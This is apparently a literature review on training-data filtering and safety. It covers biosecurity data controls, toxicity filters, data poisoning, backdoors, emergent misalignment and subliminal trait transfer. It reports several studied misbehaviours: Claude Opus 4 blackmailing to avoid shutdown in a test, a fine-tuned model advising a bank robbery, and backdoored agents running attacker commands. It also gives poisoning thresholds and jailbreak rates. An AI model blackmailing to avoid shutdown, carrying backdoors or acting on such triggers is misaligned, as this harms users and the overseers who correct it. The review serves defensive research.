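They suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The evidence for this is limited, because the rise from about $15 to $47–79 could be due entirely to each token taking about four times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. The number of tokens needed clearly increased between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but the ranges for the two largest models overlap.

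Maiwald and colleagues also report that larger models need a larger share of pretraining tokens for recovery, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger models need proportionally less further training. The two groups calculated the share differently. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models.

Suppose a small model needs 1 million tokens to recover and a model ten times larger needs 3 million. If both were pretrained on the same number of tokens, the larger model's recovery tokens are three times as large a share of its pretraining tokens as the small model's. If the larger model was pretrained on ten times as many tokens, its share is 70% smaller than the small model's. Both findings could therefore be true even if the models behave in the same way.

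There may also be a real difference between proteins and text. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from each step of further training, but that filtering had left them further behind. In their models, the larger setback outweighed the faster learning, but the balance could be different in another kind of model. The absolute amount of computing is a more useful measure of an attacker's effort than either share.

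*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training can restore some of the abilities that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 tried to exclude.

### Controlling biological data at its source

If anyone with the right data can cheaply undo a filter, then filtering needs to be combined with controls on the models or the data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controls on the models. Developers would rate each tool's risk, verify that users have a legitimate purpose, and no longer offer unrestricted downloads of the riskiest tools.

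In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) instead propose controlling the data before developers can train on it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much it could contribute to dangerous abilities in a model. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | Data | Main condition of access |
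|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which hosts they infect | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

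For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but not to train large AI models. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the secure environment.

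In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would also bind privately funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear definitions, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, partly because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary.

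The restrictions would cover only new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. They would therefore not have prevented the retraining in the ESM-2 study, which used public sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, many of which laboratories have not yet produced. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The ESM-2 study gives reason to doubt the assumption, because sequences alone were enough to restore mutation prediction. Sequences without such measurements would fall under the lightest controls.

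However, that study also found that models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalise from other families. Withholding one family's data could therefore have a targeted effect. Maiwald and colleagues call this encouraging for data controls. Two of them, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the BDL proposal.

Critics worry that restricting data would harm open science. Biologists rely on public databases to check each other's results and build new tools, and Bloomfield and colleagues agree that open access should remain the default. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with proposal co-author Jassi Pannu, gives an estimate that only 1% of biological data would face restrictions. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that legitimate researchers should have access to restricted data, but nobody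 should post it where downloads are untraceable.

A small share of all data can still include most of what a virologist needs. A researcher at the University of Virginia considers this problem in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the first weeks matter most, and vaccine designers also draw on earlier work on related viruses, which might still be restricted.

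Secure computing is expensive too, and small laboratories would need public funding to use it. Controls in one country would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kind of data. Closed datasets can also make it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* raises this problem about company and government data.

On the other hand, controlling the data could make open models easier to defend. If an attacker cannot get the data needed to undo a filter, the developer has less reason to withhold the weights.

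Researchers have not agreed on how best to reduce the risks of biological sequence models. More than 100 endorsed the general idea of data controls after a 2025 conference on biotechnology, but Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, told the US standards agency NIST that it did not expect a consensus. Developers currently decide for themselves which viruses to leave out of their training data. An NIH policy announced in mid-2026 restricts experiments that make biological agents more harmful, but it does not prohibit most computer-based work, according to The New York Times.

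## Experiments on toxic text and text about misbehaving AI

Filters for hazardous biology are meant to limit what a model knows. Developers have long used similar filters to change how a model behaves, mostly by removing insults, threats and obscenity from web text. For example, the original version of C4, a widely used web dataset, left out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Because models imitate their training data, those trained on cleaner text produce less toxic text by default, but they can also become worse at recognising toxic text and harder to correct later.

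### What toxicity filters take away

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public datasets. They scored documents with Perspective API, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text profane, insulting or threatening. For some models, they removed the documents that scored above a chosen threshold. For comparison, they also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

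Heavier filtering made the models less likely to continue a prompt with toxic text. It also made them worse at identifying toxic text, even after the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples. Models trained on data from the inverse filter did best on every identification test. The ability to identify toxic text matters to companies that use language models to moderate online discussion.

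Filtering also affected questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. The table shows the results on C4.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

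Longpre and colleagues note that the heavily filtered models may have done worse because they had less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed data and the average score rose. Another likely reason is that toxic documents in these datasets were better written, on average, than documents with low toxicity. Books had the most toxic content of any source and also ranked among the highest in quality, so a strict filter probably removes a lot of good fiction as well as abusive text.

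Longpre and colleagues advise developers to favour recognition of toxic text in pretraining and to curb toxic output by other means afterwards.

### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

If a model benefits from reading bad text but shouldn't imitate it, a developer can keep the text and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this with a method called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A classifier scores each sentence, and the researchers insert a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. When someone uses the model, the software starts the output with the "good" marker. Token Inoculation applies much the same idea to knowledge by marking hazardous biology sentences.

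The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In separate experiments, they tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and had little effect on the models' general ability.

In each experiment, filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted text. But for personal information and Python code, it moved the models' predictions further than any other method did from those of a much more capable model, which suggests a larger loss of general ability.

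Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, keeping the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. Models trained with conditional training or filtering resisted these attacks best overall, but the attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

Labelling worked better when it started early. On personal information, a model trained with markers from the beginning scored 0.0013, while one that saw markers only in the second half of training scored 0.0018 (lower is better). Both models are far smaller than any in commercial use today, so the results are better evidence that starting early helps than of how much it helps.

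### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to C4, a clean dataset, and trained models with about a billion parameters on the mixtures. The toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

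They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

- **Prompting** tells the model to be respectful.
- **Fine-tuning** trains it on examples of good answers.
- **Preference training** uses pairs of better and worse answers.
- **Steering** changes the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing it away from a direction associated with toxicity.

The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

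| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Prompting | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, although the difference was small with ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares.

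Li and colleagues think that a model with more toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions of internal activity, so the directions it uses for them overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. If "toxic" overlaps heavily with, say, "informal", steering the model away from toxicity also makes it stiff.

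In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43. The researchers made one group of concepts rare in the training data. These concepts were more entangled than the rest at first, but the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. In the language models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity were only about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity when the model had been trained on 4chan data. The improvement was much larger in some parts of the model, and steering acts on the parts where the classifiers are most accurate.

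The results with weak steering are the most convincing, because the clean model and the model trained with 4chan data predicted ordinary text about equally well, with losses of 2.63 and 2.65. Strong steering made the 4chan model's toxicity very low but also worsened its predictions much more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model.

The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80% of 200 requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained with 4chan text. A difference of that size on 200 requests could easily be due to chance.

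### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Few developers would want to add 4chan to their training data. Maini and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model about harmful material without showing it much of the original. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, using two classifiers and keeping the higher score. They then treated the text according to its score:

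1. They kept text with a score of 0 as it was.
2. For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text with explanation and context. A web page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
3. For scores of 4 and 5, it wrote conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person declines and gives a reason. It also turned these conversations into educational articles about ethics.

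Finally, they inserted a special tag at random places in unsafe text, with the tags amounting to 5% of the text's length. While the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models refused nearly all harmful requests straight after safety fine-tuning, so Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them again on harmless school mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with such requests afterwards. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds something to the row before it.

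| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus tags | about 8% |

A model trained only on the safest text was slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered data. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Because the filter removed everything with even a low harm score, the result does not show that removing only the worst text would make a model worse.

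The other steps produce larger improvements, but the refusals resemble the test quite closely. A model that has read many conversations in which someone asks for help with fraud and gets a polite refusal has practiced directly for the test. That may be a good way to train a model, but it provides less evidence about whether the model understands why fraud is wrong.

The timing of the tags mattered a great deal. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. The search procedure that uses the tags is software outside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

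Maini and colleagues found that the method had little effect on general ability. Their introduction mentions a modest increase in excessive refusals, but they report no such increase in their test of 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when the rewritten text and refusals entered a training run of 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier did not noticeably reduce general ability and seemed to improve it.

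### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for behaviour?

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of filtering out hazardous biology. Li et al. and Maini et al. suggest that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. accept this for propensities such as rudeness, but hypothesize that it does not apply to precise knowledge.

To test the idea, they tried several attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, and graded the answers to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, protected both models well, although it had been easy to undo in the biology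 experiments.

This supports the hypothesis, but the experiments differed in model size (1.7 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion), attacks and grading as well as in the type of content. A cleaner test would filter facts and behaviour out of the same dataset, train models of the same size and attack them in the same way.

The hypothesis also needs qualifying, because toxicity filters did change behaviour in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues, where models produced less toxic text by default. But filtering seems unable to make bad behaviour difficult to bring back. A model trained only on polite text already has almost everything it needs to be rude, and a few examples in the prompt may be enough, whereas a model trained without the relevant virology papers cannot answer a question about them until someone supplies the information.

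Rathi and Radford offer a different explanation, based on vocabulary. Removing medical words from a model's training data made it better at refusing health questions, which suggests that a model does not always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They attribute the improvement to the words being unfamiliar, a signal that toxic text does not provide.

They also checked whether filtered models could still tell medical words from others. A simple classifier trained on the filtered models' internal activity was only slightly worse at this than one trained on an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Their explanation also fits the document-filtered model's poor results in refusal training, since that model was still trained on many medical words in the remaining documents.

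The two explanations often lead to the same prediction, because technical knowledge usually comes with technical vocabulary. They differ on knowledge that people express in everyday words, such as how a fraudster persuades an employee to reveal a password. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that a filter could keep the precise details of such a scheme out of a model. Rathi and Radford's explanation suggests that the model would then be hard to train to refuse questions about it. Both could be true, because a model can lack information without being able to recognize when to refuse. A developer who filters such knowledge may therefore still need to show the model examples of requests it should decline.

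### Stories about dangerous AI

Some researchers worry less about toxic text than about text that shows AI systems behaving badly, including science fiction and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A chatbot learns during training that it is an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems described in its training data lie and resist being switched off, it might also learn that it should act this way.

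Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this argument in a 2025 essay and called the effect self-fulfilling misalignment. In the comments on the forum version, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, one reader proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI to see if it became worse. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more useful to test whether the effect stayed strong when such text was scattered through the pretraining data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

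In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. In May 2026, its researchers traced such behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a technical post covered in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic also said that later versions of Claude no longer attempted blackmail after it changed its training process, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

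Anthropic stated its explanation for the blackmail as a belief, and the success of the new training does not confirm it, because training can correct a behaviour whatever caused it. A model might also learn blackmail from stories about people. Training otherwise similar models with and without text about AI would test the explanation directly.

### Removing text about AI compared with adding good examples

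Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out this test with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They compared four:

- an unfiltered model
- a filtered model, trained without documents that a blocklist had flagged for discussing AI or for describing intelligent non-human characters negatively (about 9% of the pretraining documents)
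- a model trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly
- a model trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data and included news articles, research papers and film plots. In the good examples, the AI often considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it.

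The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers based some questions on articles and others on textbooks. They wrote synthetic documents only about situations like those in the article questions, to see whether the effect would carry over to the textbook questions.

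| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model's training data contained hardly any text about AIs facing important decisions, so the model had nothing to guide it in such a situation.

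The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model with extra bad examples picked it at about that rate, and the unfiltered model was not far from it. On the textbook questions, the bad examples made no difference. The filter is also an imperfect test of Turner's argument, because it removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the negative stories. Its success could mean that stories about evil AI are harmful, or that a model that has learned little about AI defaults to the ordinary standards of human conduct in the rest of its data.

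The good examples closely matched the article questions, so the fall to 9% partly reflects direct teaching. The textbook results are better evidence of a general change. Still, a model that picks the better of two described actions may not behave as well during a long task in which nobody lists the options.

Filtering and training on good examples both lowered general ability slightly, but filtering lowered it less. After further training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Scores on some individual tests fell by more than ten percentage points. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

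Tice and colleagues still see some uses for filters, such as removing detailed text about how developers monitor AI systems, because that text could help a model tell when someone is observing it.

### What survives later training

Commercial models are trained extensively after pretraining, which might erase these differences. Tice and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four models on about 2 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then used preference training. They then repeated the article questions, telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose pretraining included good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

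The effect of the bad examples reversed, and the model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the model trained on unfiltered data, though still worse than the one trained on good examples. Li and colleagues found something similar with 4chan data, where more exposure to bad text made later correction more effective. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted. Timing may therefore matter as much as content, and a developer who filters the early data lightly has reason to filter the annealing data more strictly.

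Good examples also worked when they were added late. When they were added throughout training, the model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning and preference training. When a tenth as many were added in an extra stage that made up the last 1% of pretraining, the rate was 15.2%. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model and adjust the documents if the result is poor. Filtering depends more on an early start, since Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost most of its effect when it started late.

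The benefit of the good examples persisted after harmless fine-tuning, but those examples did not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use heavily. During reinforcement learning, a model that succeeds by cheating may learn a habit that no story in its pretraining data described.

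## Experiments on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for people to read in full. Many described here contain a few thousand examples, whereas a pretraining dataset can contain billions of documents. But reading a dataset doesn't always show what a model will learn from it. Researchers have made models behave badly by training them on examples that looked only slightly wrong, and have passed preferences from one model to another by training the second on lists of numbers that the first generated.

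### Why small datasets matter and who supplies them

By the time fine-tuning begins, a model has learned many ways of behaving from its pretraining data. A few examples can change which of these it displays without teaching it anything new. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in Olmo 3's internal activity that correspond to character traits after about 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions could still steer the finished assistant. Fine-tuning examples also resemble each other more than web pages do, so they probably tend to adjust the model in the same way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier research in which ten examples were enough to make a model answer all kinds of harmful questions.

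Developers write some fine-tuning examples themselves and get others from contractors and public datasets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, although researchers know less about how practical this is than about planting text on the public web. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

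Customers upload their own data to fine-tuning services. Other models also generate fine-tuning examples, often through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers.

### Narrow bad examples can cause broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

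Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also tested bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked the resulting models 44 questions designed to bring out misconduct.

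Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, one model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. On average, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A filter that removes only obvious errors would therefore leave the more harmful examples in the data.

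The effect also appears in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of bad medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that such rates depend on the dataset, model and training setup, so they are not a general estimate of the risk.

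These datasets still caused misalignment after their creators removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. A filter that checks facts could catch more of the remaining bad advice, but a hazard filter isn't designed to flag bad advice about brakes. The purpose of an example also matters. Egler and colleagues included a dataset of insecure code written for teaching, which does not cause emergent misalignment. A filter applied only to the code could easily treat this dataset the same as insecure code that does.

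### Why the misconduct spreads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, who tend to behave badly in other ways too.

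*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one subject and fits the training examples better. A model can learn the confined version only if the training also penalises changes beyond that subject.

Vetter and colleagues found that whether fine-tuning on stories about villains causes misalignment depends partly on the form of the text. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had turned it into questions and answers.

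### How clean a dataset has to be

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. A filter could therefore miss some unintentional mistakes in a developer's dataset and still prevent the effect. The researchers warn that these percentages are not safe limits, because deliberate poisoning can work with far smaller shares of bad data.

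The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues claim this only for emergent misalignment and do not expect every kind of bad behaviour to be as easy to reverse.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

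Wrong advice at least leaves something for a careful reader to find. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves no visible trace of the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers.
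2. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, they mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. But the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt they had used in training, the same kind of student mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers.

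The effect also depended on how Nief and colleagues trained the student. It appeared when they trained an adapter of a suitable size, using a common method called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That is less reassuring for customers of a fine-tuning service, who may not know which method it uses. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its procedure.

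Stricter filtering did not stop traits from passing through the data. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the data, yet the traits still passed. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers and checked them with two language-model judges and keyword filters. Two of five traits passed strongly to GPT-4.1 nano, two passed weakly and one showed no significant effect.

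Most of these traits are harmless preferences, but distillation can also pass harmful traits between models. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes experiments in which a tendency to blackmail passed to student models even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed it.

A filter that checks one example at a time cannot detect a trait that no example displays. Knowing the source of the data may help more. In the number experiments, the trait transferred only when the teacher and student started from the same model, so a developer could avoid training a model on outputs from an untrusted version of the same model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods for preventing subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for.

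### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Attackers often poison data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

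At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A percentage can therefore make a filter sound safer than it is. Suppose a filter leaves a dataset in which only 0.001% of the tokens are poisoned. For the 13-billion-parameter model, with 260 billion tokens, that is 2.6 million poisoned tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. This is six times the number that worked. A more useful calculation is

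poisoned documents left = documents planted × (1 − recall)

If the filter removes 98% of planted documents, an attacker would have to plant 12,500 for 250 to remain. This is 50 times as many as without the filter, but the factor does not increase as the training set grows.

The result comes from a simple attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a filter would have caught the documents. An ordinary quality filter might well remove gibberish. In a related experiment on switching languages, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

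Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, has since shown that a more dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training. Zhang pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack worked better on larger models and sometimes succeeded with only 0.0005% of the data poisoned.

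### Clean data can make poison stronger

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

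This seems to conflict with the emergent misalignment experiments, where a dataset needed a large share of bad answers to cause misalignment. The trigger probably explains the difference, because clean examples without it don't show the model how to behave when it appears, whereas correct health advice directly contradicts wrong health advice.

Adding clean examples can make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples and saw no effect. When they fine-tuned it on the same examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the model showed the planted behaviour in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. In a separate experiment on misalignment, fine-tuning on poisoned examples alone gave a misalignment rate of 6.7%, about the same as before fine-tuning, while a mixture of poisoned and clean examples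 raised it to 15.7%. They suggest that the contrast with clean data leads the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

These experiments show that a dataset can pass a test on its own but cause harm when combined with another, so a developer should test the mixture it intends to train on. Because the experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, they don't show how often this happens by accident.

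### Checking customers' data

A company that offers fine-tuning can check the uploaded data, the finished model and how people use it. Egler and colleagues list all three as existing defences, and cite OpenAI and Microsoft documentation describing safety evaluations of the fine-tuned model. The UK government also advises companies to audit customers' data.

The simplest check is a classifier that scores each uploaded example for harmful content. It can stop a customer who uploads plainly dangerous instructions, but Egler and colleagues collected eight harmful datasets in which each example looked harmless. Basic content moderation could not detect these datasets, and the researchers trained a model on each one through OpenAI's service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also reports that moderation systems did not fully protect GPT models against poisoned fine-tuning data. In its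 tests of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoning.

A better check considers the dataset as a whole. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it:

1. An AI agent samples 100–200 of the 1,000 examples and reports any patterns that might corrupt the model.
2. A language model uses the report to score how consistently the data encourages a particular kind of misconduct, such as deception.
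3. A statistical formula combines this with the dataset's highest score for any kind of misconduct, how often the misconduct appeared in earlier experiments, and how often the model already chooses misaligned answers.

The researchers tested the method on five models more capable than those they had used to develop it. Given one case in which misconduct increased and one in which it didn't, the method ranked the first higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% for the best of the leading language models the researchers asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of case, the method's yes-or-no predictions were right 69.7% of the time.

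Adding the forecaster's scores to a language-model classifier also helped it find harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. When the researchers removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests of conduct. But in open-ended conversations, they behaved little better than models trained on the full dataset.

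A developer who is unsure about an example can label it instead of removing it. One method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything*, leaving bad examples unlabelled quickly made the behaviour more common, while labelling good examples by mistake did little harm. This favours labelling examples even on slight suspicion. But the misalignment that Clarke and colleagues produced with mixed data appeared under this kind of instruction, so anyone who supplies one may still be able to elicit the behaviour.

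### Measuring the model's reaction to the data

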